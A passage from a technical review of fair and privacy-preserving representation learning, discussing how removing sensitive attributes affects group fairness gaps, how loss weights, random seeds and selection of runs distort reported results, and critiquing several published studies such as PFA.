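The gap remains even after complete removal. At 50%, the representation alone carries no information about group membership, but among people with a positive label, U is 1 for 90% of those in group A and 50% of those in group B.

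The last column shows what a fairness loss could achieve. Below the threshold, the most accurate classifier with equal true positive rates still switches rules according to the marker. It is less accurate than always using U, by 0.4 points at 79%, 4 points at 70% and 12 points when the marker is useless. A larger fairness weight can therefore make up for stronger removal, but more accuracy is lost as removal gets stronger.

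### What a coarse grid of weights would miss

Suppose a weight sweep on this example produces three models, with leakage of 95%, 90% and 85%. It would show no effect of removal on the equal opportunity gap. A sweep with leakage of 75%, 65% and 55% would also show no effect, because the gap stays at 40 points. If one setting leaks 90% and the next 70%, the jump is visible, but a straight line between the two points gives a gap of 20 points at 80% leakage, a value that neither rule produces.

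Researchers should therefore test more weights between neighbouring settings whose true positive rates differ sharply. Plotting the gap against measured leakage also helps, because equal increases in the weight can change leakage by very different amounts.

Real data would probably give a smoother curve. The jump is sudden because the marker is equally reliable for everyone. If group membership is obvious for some people and doubtful for others, the classifier stops relying on the marker for one person after another, and the gap widens gradually. Paul and colleagues found that the gap widened at the highest privacy weights on two tasks, which is compatible with such a curve, but they didn't test for this mechanism.

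The example also assumes that removal only degrades the marker. If the original inputs reveal the group, an encoder could instead output only one bit, equal to U for people in A and V for people in B. That bit is 1 for half of each group, so it reveals nothing about the group, yet it gives a true positive rate of 90% in both. The training objective favours this solution, but training may not find it. LEACE and other methods that linearly edit finished vectors cannot compute this bit.

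### The case for knowing the group

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with the same structure. In one group's culture, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the pattern is reversed. An organisation that doesn't know the first group's culture may look for talent in economics. It can then hire equal shares of both groups and still choose the wrong people from the first. The paper attributes these errors to ignoring group membership.

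"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes measuring how similar two people are for the task at hand, then requiring the classifier to treat similar people similarly. In the two-rule example, a sensible measure would rate a person from A with U = 1 as similar to a person from B with V = 1. Applying that measure requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

*To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compares the best common rule, which doesn't take the group as an input, with the best pair of separate classifiers, judging each by how it performs on the group that fares worse. The difference is largest when the groups have similar inputs but need different rules. In the two-rule example without a marker, separate classifiers make errors for 10% of each group, while the best common rule makes errors for at least 30% of the worse-off group, even with more data or a more flexible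 model.

A privacy loss trains the encoder to make the groups' representations similar, which moves the task closer to Wang and colleagues' worst case if the groups need different rules. This particular problem doesn't arise if they need the same rule. Separate classifiers, though, can overfit a group with few training examples.

In medicine, some groups plausibly need different rules. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, point out that a disease may take different forms in different groups. Body tissue may also obscure the image more in one group, and a model should then make less confident predictions for that group.

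Suppose that most sick patients in one group have severe disease and most in the other have mild disease. If the representation must have the same distribution for both groups' sick patients, the encoder has to place some mild cases from one group where it places severe cases from the other, so these patients get the same predicted risk. The encoder then treats similar patients from different groups differently. Petersen and colleagues conclude that hiding demographic attributes is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Their argument is theoretical and concerns complete removal. They think milder penalties, which only discourage unnecessarily strong encoding of the group, may be useful.

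### Task information lost along with the attribute

Removal can also widen the gap between groups by damaging task features that are correlated with the attribute, because one group may depend on those features more than another. A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that the model lost a useful marker. On the chest X-rays, for example, LEACE made treated collapsed lungs much harder for a linear classifier to detect than untreated ones.

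Two tests can separate these explanations. The first is to give the classifier the true group label, retrain it on the edited representations and see whether the gap closes. It would close in the two-rule example, because U and V are intact. The second is to train a separate classifier for each group, before and after removal. These classifiers don't need a marker, so if one group's performance still drops, its members' representations have probably lost usable task information. Both tests need enough people in the smaller group.

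*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) describes a subtler cause, which operates even when removal leaves all the task features intact. When a model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find the set with the smallest weights. Removing a feature changes which set training finds.

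In their example, the quantity to predict is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the feature that might be removed is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0. Without s, the model learns weights of 2, 0 and 0 for the three features. With s, it can fit the example using smaller weights, 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which together amount to weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the three features. The model with s therefore has the correct weight on z₂ but the wrong sign on z₃. Removing s makes predictions less accurate for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and more accurate for one whose members differ mainly in z₃.

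Khani and Liang also measured each group's accuracy in experiments with neural networks. One network predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and the removed feature was whether the person wore earrings. Another rated the toxicity of comments, and the removed features were words naming identities. Average accuracy fell after removal, but the change in accuracy for individual groups ranged from a 30% increase to a 7% decrease.

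### Losses that pull against each other

The privacy and fairness losses may also conflict during training. Each loss has a gradient, the direction of change in the encoder's parameters that would increase that loss fastest. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, a step that reduces one loss can increase the other.

Suppose an encoder has two parameters. The gradient of the fairness penalty is (1, 0), and the gradient of the privacy loss that training is meant to reduce is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6. If the privacy loss has weight λ and the fairness penalty has weight μ, a small training step changes the first parameter in proportion to 0.6λ − μ. The fairness penalty rises with that parameter, so when λ is more than about 1.7 times μ, the step makes treatment less equal.

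Computing this cosine for the encoder's gradients at regular intervals would reveal such a conflict. Paul and colleagues report only outcomes, some of which suggest a conflict. On the chest X-rays, for instance, training for fairness alone improved fairness more than training for both fairness and privacy. But a lost marker or damaged task features could produce the same outcome. Even a strongly negative cosine would show only that the losses competed along the path that training took, and another encoder might still satisfy both.

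### Gaps that close because everyone does worse

A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for every group, which researchers call levelling down. This makes measured treatment more equal, so it can hide the effects of the mechanisms above. Kamalaruban, Anderson and colleagues (2025) provide a likely case in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*. They trained classifiers to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, with and without an adversary that predicts gender.

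With the adversary, the gap in true positive rates between women and men narrowed from 4.2 to 3.2 points, but the overall true positive rate fell from 92.2% to 88.1%. If the same gender stayed ahead, the rate must have fallen by three to five points for both women and men. The narrowing is also smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 1.3 points. The gap in false positive rates widened from 0.6 to 2.3 points.

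A smaller gap between groups can mean that the worse-off group gained or that both groups lost. The second case, levelling down, is easy to detect if a study reports each group's true and false positive rates before and after removal.

### When the marker feeds a harmful shortcut

Removing the marker can also make treatment much more equal. Suppose two groups are equally large and U equals the label for 80% of people in each, so both groups need the same rule. Because of how the training data were collected, 90% of the examples from group A are positive and 90% of those from group B are negative. With a reliable marker, the most accurate classifier on these data ignores U and predicts positive for everyone in A and negative for everyone in B.

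The company now uses the model on a population in which half of each group is positive. The true positive rate is 100% in A and 0% in B, and accuracy is 50%. If the representation had contained no marker, the classifier would have had to use U, and the true positive rate in both groups would have been 80%. Accuracy would also have been 80%.

In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a shortcut like this. They selected CelebA photographs so that wearing a necktie was correlated with smiling, trained a smile classifier on them and tested it on photographs without that correlation. Maps of which pixels influenced the predictions showed that the necktie area had considerable influence.

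They then suppressed the necktie concept inside the network without using a fairness term in the loss. This reduced the differences in error rates between people with and without neckties, but accuracy also fell. Because the researchers had enforced the correlation themselves, the experiment cannot show how common such shortcuts are in ordinary data.

Removal can therefore help or harm, depending partly on what the model uses group membership for. It helps to check whether the relationship between group, features and label in the training data also holds for the people the model will be used on.

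### Using the attribute only in training

To avoid using someone's gender in a decision, adversarial removal uses it during training but withholds it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that methods like this are worse than using the attribute openly.

Lipton and colleagues' main theorem concerns rules that select a given share of women and a given share of men. The most accurate such rule ranks people within each gender by their probability of a positive label and selects from the top of each list, in effect using a separate threshold for each gender. A model without access to gender that selects the same shares can match this accuracy only if it makes the same decisions. The theorem covers equal or nearly equal selection rates, but they note that it doesn't directly apply to equal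 opportunity.

In a simulated hiring example, past employers hired on work experience alone. Women had less experience on average and longer hair, but hair length had not affected hiring. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to equalise hiring rates between men and women without seeing gender at decision time. The model nearly equalised the rates by favouring applicants with long hair. It therefore rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the past employers would have hired, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

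The researchers found a similar pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Admission rates for women and men were nearly equal, so they introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Other information in the applications predicted gender only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59. The training-only method changed the decisions for 43 applicants from admission to rejection, and five of those applicants were women.

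An ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The training-only method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Using separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that training-only methods do not account for why the groups differ, and so may worsen the injustice they are meant to address. However, openly using the attribute reveals it to whoever runs the model. Wang and colleagues also note that treating people differently by a sensitive attribute can be illegal in hiring, but legal and ethical in healthcare.

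### Keeping the attribute in a noisy channel

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sensitive attribute in the representation but adds noise to it. The method adds two small trainable modules to a fixed image network, one to compute a vector for the task and the other to compute a vector for the sensitive attribute. It limits the second vector's length, adds random noise to each coordinate and appends the result to the task vector. The task classifier receives the combined vector. Other losses narrow the demographic parity gap and encourage the two vectors to hold different information.

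The effect of the noise on fairness varied. The table compares the method with and without noise and gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Task and groups | Parity gap, without → with noise | Equal opportunity gap, without → with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, by gender | 12.3 → 9.1 | 4.4 → 0.7 |
| Big nose, by age | 27.2 → 22.9 | 13.5 → 17.3 |

On the second task, blurring age made selection rates more equal but true positive rates less equal. We would expect this if the classifier had been applying different rules to different ages, but the evidence is weak because Tang and colleagues chose the most accurate run of each version separately. Other differences between the runs may explain the result.

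The reported results also overstate privacy. On the smiling task, an attacker predicted gender from the combined vector with a balanced accuracy of only 51.7%. But the combined vector contains the task vector unchanged, so an attacker can discard the noisy coordinates and use the task vector alone, which raised balanced accuracy to 68.6%. An attacker who can obtain the same person's representation repeatedly, with new noise each time, can also average out the noise. With 50 draws, balanced accuracy rose to 92.3%.

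A more basic problem is that noise cannot hide the group from an attacker and still reveal it to a classifier that sees the same vector. The attacker scored 50.2% from a single draw of the noisy vector alone, and a marker that weak is equally useless to the classifier. In the two-rule example, the classifier stops switching rules once the marker's reliability falls below 80%.

### Leaving the attribute with a separate party

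The alternative is to give different people access to different information. In the setup Kamalaruban and colleagues consider, a developer has photographs with task labels, and a compliance officer has other photographs with gender labels. The method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a large network's weights fixed and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. The developer and the compliance officer exchange adapters but never their data or classifiers.

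In the most successful version, the officer trains an adapter to predict gender. The developer then trains a task adapter with an added penalty, the orthogonality loss, meant to keep the two adapters unrelated. When the task was to recognise baldness, this reduced the gap in true positive rates from 43.3 points to 1.7, and overall accuracy rose slightly. On the other three tasks, where the original gaps were between 2.8 and 7.0 points, the changes were small.

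The result for baldness rests on very few women. The published selection rates imply that the ordinary model labelled only about six women in the test set as bald, so recognising one or two more women correctly could account for much of the improvement. The ordinary model's gap also had a standard deviation of 18.1 points across three training runs.

It is also unclear why the penalty worked. The printed formula is smallest when the two adapters match, which would encourage the developer's model to use features that predict gender. This is probably a misprint, but if the code follows the formula, more information about gender may have made treatment more equal in this experiment.

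The arrangement protects the officer's gender labels, which is a different goal from hiding gender in the developer's representations. Kamalaruban and colleagues didn't test how well an attacker could predict gender from those representations. The officer's adapter may help such an attacker, because it is designed to bring out gender information.

Separation is also useful for auditing. Someone has to know people's groups to measure any gap between them, but an officer can measure it from the developer's predictions without giving the developer the group labels.

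Dwork and colleagues suggested a stricter separation, in which a trusted data owner classifies people and gives the company only the results. In the two-rule example, an owner who knows everyone's group can use rule U for group A and rule V for group B. The true positive rate is then 90% in both groups. Half of each group gets a positive decision, so the decision reveals nothing about a person's group. This works only if the recipient needs nothing beyond the decision, which rules out face templates and shared X-ray vectors.

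## How far do the results depend on tuning, chance and selection?

Two teams can use the same data and the same privacy weight and still get models that differ in leakage and group fairness. The weight's effect depends on other training choices, and even runs with identical settings can differ in group fairness by several percentage points, which is as large as many of the effects in weight sweeps. Researchers who try many settings and publish the best results also overstate how well their methods work, because those results are partly due to luck.

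### Why a weight of 10 has no fixed meaning

The weight multiplies a loss, so its effect depends on how large that loss is. Suppose one team averages the adversary's loss over a batch of 64 people and another sums it, while both average the task loss. A weight of 10 in the second team's code then has the same effect as a weight of 640 in the first team's. Some papers multiply the privacy loss by λ and the task loss by 1 − λ, so a reported λ of 0.7 corresponds to a weight of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, in the notation used here.

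Published weights vary by a factor of at least a million. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) used 0.001 for an adversary's loss, while *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting* (2019) describes models with weights of only 0.06 and 0.15 as fair. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021) tried values from 0.1 to 3 and settled on 1. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 on the Adult data. These weights don't show which method removed the most sensitive information.

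A loss weight doesn't fix a level of privacy, so someone who needs a particular level has to find the right weight by trial and error, with a full training run for each try. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, reproduce an example with a different kind of penalty, where it took seven runs to find a weight that set half of a network's parameters to zero.

Sometimes no weight gives the required level. In another of their examples, the model has a single parameter x between 0 and π/2, the task loss is cos x, and the quantity to be limited is sin x. If the weight is below 1, the weighted sum is smallest at x = π/2, where the limited quantity is 1. If the weight is above 1, the sum is smallest at x = 0, where the quantity is 0. A value of 0.5 is possible (at x = π/6), but no weight produces it. A sweep over weights would suggest an all-or-nothing trade-off, although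 the jump comes from adding the losses together. Convexity would rule out this problem, but neural networks are not convex, so a sudden collapse at some privacy weight does not prove that intermediate solutions don't exist.

The adversary's size and number of training steps matter too, because they change the gradient that the weight multiplies. *fAux* (2022) gave its adversary several passes through the data for each update of the main model, because training could otherwise be unstable. Its stated weight was only a starting value, which then shrank exponentially. A weight of 10 that shrinks by 10% after each pass falls to about 1.2 after 20 passes.

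The effect of a loss weight depends on the optimiser and its learning rate too. In plain gradient descent, multiplying the privacy weight by ten makes the privacy part of each encoder step ten times as large, as if the learning rate had gone up for that loss alone. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so at large weights the steps stay about the same size and the task's share of them shrinks. The outcome can also depend on the initial parameters.

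*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 45,079 experiments, tested how well the weight on the fairness term controls fairness. For most methods, a larger weight produced smaller fairness gaps. The exception was adversarial debiasing, in which the adversary sees the model's predictions. Its results were scattered across the plots in no consistent order. But LAFTR, whose adversary sees the representation, had the most stable fairness during training of all the methods tested, so the difficulty doesn't affect every adversarial method equally.

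*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) also found a wide scatter. It trained adversarial models five times for each of many combinations of hyperparameters and weights, then grouped them by the fairness they achieved. Within each group, accuracy varied much more for ordinary adversarial training than for the paper's own variant. The best accuracies were similar, so reporting only the best models would have hidden this difference.

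### One weight, 22 pairs of attributes

The same weight can have different effects on different attributes, even if two experiments share all their code. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Disparate Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Adversarial Learning via Attribute Correlation*, trained face models on 22 combinations of a task and an attribute to hide, such as recognising a smile while hiding gender. They set the weight λ to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with 1 − λ on the task loss.

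They measured leakage as the share of an ordinary classifier's advantage over guessing that remains after the removal. Suppose guessing identifies gender with 50% accuracy, an ordinary classifier with 95%, and a classifier trained on the new representation with 59%. The leakage is then (59 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 9/45, or 20%. They measured utility in the same way.

At λ = 0.5, a model that detected heavy makeup while hiding gender lost about 10% of its task accuracy and still leaked much more about gender than a model that detected smiles. A correlation between makeup and gender in the training photographs cannot explain the difference, because the researchers had balanced the photographs to remove it. They suggest that the two attributes depend on the same visual features.

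To test this, they trained a network to describe faces with features that are as independent of each other as possible. They then fitted a classifier for each attribute to those features and compared the classifiers' weights. Greater overlap between the weights tended to go with lower utility (a correlation of −0.63) and more leakage (0.58). Overlap accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in utility and a third of the variation in leakage.

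In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues resampled the training data to vary the statistical association between the two attributes. A weak association made little difference to utility. Once about five-sixths of the training images followed the same pattern (for instance, makeup on women and none on men), both utility and privacy tended to get much worse. Based on these trends, they recommend, for example, keeping λ at or below 0.5 for moderately strong associations and raising it to 0.7 for very strong ones. Three weights are weak evidence for such rules, and the cut-offs would probably change with the network or the optimiser, for the reasons given above. The finding that a good weight depends on the pair of attributes seems much more reliable.

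### A threshold can reverse the result

Tuning continues after training, because someone has to choose the score above which the decision is positive. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compared an ordinary model on Adult with one whose representation was trained to be independent of the sensitive attribute. It evaluated both models at the standard threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold tuned on validation data to maximize the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Gaps are in percentage points.

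| | Tuned threshold (about 0.2) | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap, ordinary model | 40 | 24 |
| Demographic parity gap, attribute hidden | 4 | 1 |
| Gap in error rates, ordinary model | 28 | 39 |
| Gap in error rates, attribute hidden | 40 | 6 |

Hiding the attribute narrowed the parity gap at both thresholds, but it widened the gap in error rates by 12 points at the tuned threshold and narrowed it by 33 points at 0.5. Part of the apparent success at 0.5 may be levelling down. The model's accuracy there was 78%, not far above the 75% from predicting a low income for everyone in the standard Adult data, so it probably gave few people in either group a positive decision.

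### How much identical training runs differ

Training a neural network involves chance, mainly in the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict whether people in California earn more than $50,000. They measured the gap between women and men by averaging the differences in true and false positive rates.

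They found that the order of the data matters far more than the starting parameters. When runs shared the data order but started from different parameters, their gaps rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared the starting parameters but not the order, the correlation was 0.04. The same experiment on smiles in CelebA gave correlations of 0.92 and 0.01.

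The explanation is that high-income women were the smallest group in the data, and their predictions changed during training almost twice as often as those of any other group. A few recent batches can push many of these borderline cases across the threshold. This changes the true positive rate for women but barely affects overall performance, because the group is small.

The stopping rule can therefore affect the reported gap much as the random seed does. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiment, the gap kept jumping between consecutive passes through the data long after overall performance had settled, even after 3,000 passes, so stopping one pass later could change the result considerably. The gaps within a single run had a similar spread to those across 200 separate runs. Han and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate step by step and stopping once it is very small gives more stable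 values, which makes sense if the last few updates cause the jumps.

Early stopping also makes the result depend less directly on the loss weight, because training may end before the model reaches the balance that the weight implies. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) points out that researchers usually stop when predictive performance levels off, though the training loss may still be changing.

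Training a model twice with the same seed can still produce different results. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences grow during training. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, trained 27 kinds of model 16 times each with everything fixed, including the seed. For one method on CelebA, the demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 points. That was the largest range they found for any method, and for some others the gap varied by less than 0.1 points.

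Qian and colleagues tested gradient reversal, the technique behind many privacy losses, by measuring how much each model exaggerated associations in its training data. Averaged over 16 runs, the score was 8.7% with gradient reversal and 7.4% without it, so the technique increased the exaggeration on average. But one run with gradient reversal scored 6.1% and one without it scored 7.8%, and a team that had trained only those two models would have reported an improvement. Qian and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning and found that only 11 used more than one run.

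Fairness can vary widely between training runs even when accuracy is stable. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned more than a dozen language models to detect toxic text and found that a different random start can change group fairness even more than it changes accuracy. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), the standard deviation of LAFTR's results on CelebA was 0.19 points for accuracy and 1.66 points for its equal-error-rates score. That fairness score differed from the ordinary model's by 0.76 points, less than half its standard deviation.

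### Comparing chance with a deliberate change

Varying a loss weight is informative only if it changes the results more than chance does. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, made this comparison for speech recognition by training a model with different degrees of audio compression and several random seeds, then measuring how much word error rates differed across groups of speakers.

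For ethnicity, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the main measure of the gap and compression for 8.3%. For gender, compression accounted for 87.5% and the seed for 9.4%. Chance can thus explain most of the variation in one fairness measure and little of it in another, even in the same set of models. The usual check, on new recordings of the kind used in training, did not reveal the spread between seeds. Error rates there differed by only 0.04 points, compared with 8.57 points on a collection from another source.

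A larger test set does little to reduce the variation between seeds, because the models themselves differ. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their accent test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the uncertainty from sampling the test data shrank to a ninth, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. But with 960 hours of training speech instead of 460, the seed caused more variation than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23.

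Their rule for comparing two single runs also applies to neighbouring weights in a sweep. If a gap varies between identical runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ. In 95% of cases, chance alone produces a difference smaller than 1.96 × √2 σ, or about 2.77σ. With σ = 2 points, two models would have to differ by more than 5.5 points to exceed that threshold. With three runs per weight, the averages would have to differ by more than 3.2 points.

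Some methods are much more stable. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 20 seeds to rerun a correction method based on logistic regression on data from about 42,000 students, and the results hardly changed. Training a logistic regression is a convex problem, so different runs reach nearly the same solution. Neural networks can be fairly stable too. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, results differed more between methods than between seeds on most datasets.

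Results also vary more by chance on small datasets. Han and colleagues trained ordinary models ten times with different seeds and different splits into training and test data. On Adult, with about 45,000 people, the parity gap between women and men was 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7. On German Credit, with 1,000 people, it was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4. A two-point change would therefore stand out on Adult but could easily be chance on German Credit.

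### The best of fifty

Suppose researchers try 50 equally good settings, and measured accuracy varies between them only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 50 independent, normally distributed results is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning setting will look about 4.5 points better than average even though it is no better than the others. With 10 settings the expected lead is 3.1 points, and with 100 it is 5.0.

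Averaging several of the best results reduces the distortion only slightly. The best five of the 50 are on average 3.4 points above the mean, and their standard deviation is typically only 0.8 points, compared with 2 for all 50. A table reporting their mean and standard deviation would make the result look both good and precise.

Selecting settings by a threshold favors lucky measurements in the same way. If every setting has a true parity gap of 6 points and the measured gap has a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of the measured gaps will be 5 points or less. Out of 50 settings, about 15 would pass a 5-point limit even though none truly meets it.

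Ganesh and colleagues observed this effect in real models. The more trained models they sampled, the smaller the best gap they found, and it made no difference whether the models came from new seeds or from other passes of the same run. Large searches are common. *FairGrad* (2022), for instance, tried 90 hyperparameter combinations for its adversarial baseline alone. Searching is legitimate, but the selected model's score is an unbiased estimate only if it is measured on data that wasn't used to select the model.

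### A worked case: the PFA study

Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, present PFA, a method that combines all three goals in one training objective. It has the usual encoder, task classifier and training adversary, and the attribute to hide is gender. The encoder's loss is a weighted sum of a prediction loss, a privacy loss and a fairness loss (the difference between women's and men's average scores), with weights that add up to 1. They compare PFA with four other methods on five datasets and conclude that it offers the best overall balance.

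The main results for PFA come from a similar selection. Ekanayake and colleagues tried 50 settings of PFA on each dataset. They kept those with a parity gap of at most 5 points and an attacker's score of at most 65%, or those closest to these limits, and averaged the five with the highest accuracy. The standard deviations in the table therefore measure variation among five selected settings and show little about how much the results of a new training run would differ.

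They treated the other methods similarly, trying 80 settings for two of them, so the comparison isn't rigged. But because of selection, small differences can't be interpreted, such as the one on Adult between PFA's accuracy of 83.19% and PFairDP's 83.00%. On German Credit, PFA's parity gap is 2.7 points, but by Han and colleagues' figures, roughly three in ten ordinary models would have a measured gap below 5 points on those data by chance.

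The privacy column is also hard to interpret because it appears to show an attacker's plain accuracy, for which the paper treats 50% as ideal. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, 80.9% of the people are men, so an attacker can reach that accuracy by always answering "man". The two noise-based rivals score 80.4% and 80.3%, which suggests that their attackers learned nothing. PFA's 54.8% looks far better, but an attacker with that score could do better by always answering "man". On Adult, that strategy gives about 67%, so PFA's 67.2% is little evidence of a leak, even though it is well above 50%. Balanced accuracy would have avoided both misreadings.

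In all cases, the attacker sees only the model's output scores. The study therefore provides no evidence about how much the representation itself reveals.

### What three weight choices can show

Ekanayake and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that switches off parts of a method, to show that each weight has its intended effect. They used three settings per dataset, each with one weight at zero and the other two at 0.5. The table leaves out the setting without a prediction loss and gives gaps in percentage points.

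| Dataset | Parity gap, no fairness loss | Parity gap, no privacy loss | Attacker, no fairness loss | Attacker, no privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.8 | 0.0 | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gender Pay Gap | 0.5 | 0.0 | 61.4% | 99.7% |
| COMPAS | 10.4 | 3.7 | 84.1% | 99.8% |
| MEPS (health care) | 11.9 | 11.8 | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| German Credit | 13.3 | 14.3 | 97.3% | 100.0% |

On Adult and COMPAS, the gap was clearly smaller with the fairness loss than without it. On MEPS it was practically the same, and on German Credit it was 13.3 points without the fairness loss and 14.3 with it. These results cannot show that the fairness loss alone caused any of the differences, because each step from one setting to another changes two weights at once, and the setting with the fairness loss lacks the privacy loss.

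The column headings in the table above also depend on which loss each weight controls. The equation for the encoder's loss assigns β to privacy and γ to fairness, but the text about the ablation reverses them. The table follows the text, which fits the numbers better. Under the equation's labels, the attacker would do best on every dataset with the privacy loss on and the fairness loss off.

Going by the text's labels, the results on Adult show that the same privacy weight can go with very different attacker scores. With the weight at 0.5, the attacker scored 96.4% in the setting without a prediction loss and 67.7% in the setting without a fairness loss.

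The accuracy figures raise more serious doubts. On COMPAS, two of the three ablation settings predict reoffending with 100.0% and 99.8% accuracy, while PFA reaches 67.1% in the main table and Han and colleagues' ordinary models reached about 67%. On German Credit, the corresponding figures are 100.0% and 99.5% in the ablation, 81.8% in the main table and about 75% for ordinary models. Nobody can predict reoffending almost perfectly from such records. Perhaps the ablation tested models on their own training data, or the inputs revealed the outcome. Either way, the ablation results are not comparable with the main results.

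The most puzzling entry is for Adult without the privacy loss, where the parity gap is zero yet the attacker identifies everyone's gender. These can both be true because the gap depends on yes/no decisions, whereas the attacker sees the underlying scores. Suppose every woman gets a score of 0.25, half of the men get 0.24 and the other half get 0.26. The average scores are equal, so the fairness loss is zero. Nobody reaches 0.5, so everyone gets a "no" and the parity gap is also zero. But the score reveals each person's gender. PFA's encoder receives gender as an input, so it could produce this pattern. The accuracy in this setting, 73.8%, is also about what answering "no" for everyone would give.

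Another table gives other fairness measures for PFA, and at least one entry must be wrong. On the Gender Pay Gap data, the equal opportunity gap is 33.4 points and the equalized odds gap is 7.8. The paper defines the equalized odds gap as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so it must be at least half the equal opportunity gap, or 16.7 points.

Some of the results still hold up. On Adult, PFA's selected models have a parity gap of 1.6 points, compared with 16.7 for Han and colleagues' ordinary models, and an accuracy of 83.2% compared with 85.4%. Even if PFA's gap had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the lowest of 50 would be only about 7 points below the average, so chance cannot explain a difference of 15 points. On COMPAS, the gap is 3.6 points compared with 13.4, at about the same accuracy. The two studies prepared their data differently, so the comparison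 is rough, but training with a fairness loss very probably made selection rates more equal on both datasets. Measuring how much the privacy loss increased or reduced this effect would require comparing settings that differ only in the privacy weight.

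## How should such a trade-off be compared and reported?

Even when only the privacy weight changes, a sweep shows just what one training procedure achieved. People choosing a method usually want to know how much task performance they must give up for a given level of leakage or a given gap between groups. The frontier, which consists of the settings that no other setting beats on one measure without doing worse on another, would show this. A sweep only estimates the frontier, and the estimate can be off in either direction.

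### What a sweep leaves out

Suppose the most accurate model in a sweep, among those with at most 55% leakage, has an accuracy of 80%. A better network may reach 85% within the same limit, so the sweep can make the trade-off look too harsh. But the 55% was measured only with the attackers that the researchers tried. If a stronger attacker scores 70%, the sweep made the trade-off look too mild.

A weighted sum can also miss good settings even when training works perfectly. In this invented example, only three models are available, and leakage runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect prediction).

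| Model | Error | Leakage | Same leakage as balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 70% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| C | 0.25 | 0.05 | 52.5% |

No model beats another on both measures. Suppose a company chooses the model with the smallest value of error + λ × leakage. B has a smaller sum than A only if 0.20 + 0.25λ is less than 0.10 + 0.40λ, which requires λ above 0.67. B has a smaller sum than C only if λ is below 0.25. No λ meets both conditions, so the choice switches directly from A to C at a λ of about 0.43. A company that can accept leakage of up to 0.30 should choose B, but it would never find B by varying λ.

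On a plot of leakage against error, B lies above the straight line from A to C. Weighted sums cannot reach it because, as Ramirez and colleagues note, they can reach only the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, the line a string would follow if pulled tight underneath the points. In a convex problem this limit doesn't matter, because a model with parameters two-thirds of the way from A to C would have an error of at most 0.20 and leakage of at most 0.17, so B would not be on the frontier. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) therefore concludes that sweeping the weights should be enough, "at least for convex setups".

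Neural networks are not convex, and the problem appears even in very simple ones. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks in which several prediction tasks share a hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss at once, so there is no trade-off. With fewer units, improving one task can worsen another. For three tasks sharing one unit, the achievable results form four curved surfaces, and a balanced result can lie in a valley where surfaces meet that no choice of weights can reach. The tasks don't include an adversary, so the theorem doesn't directly cover privacy losses.

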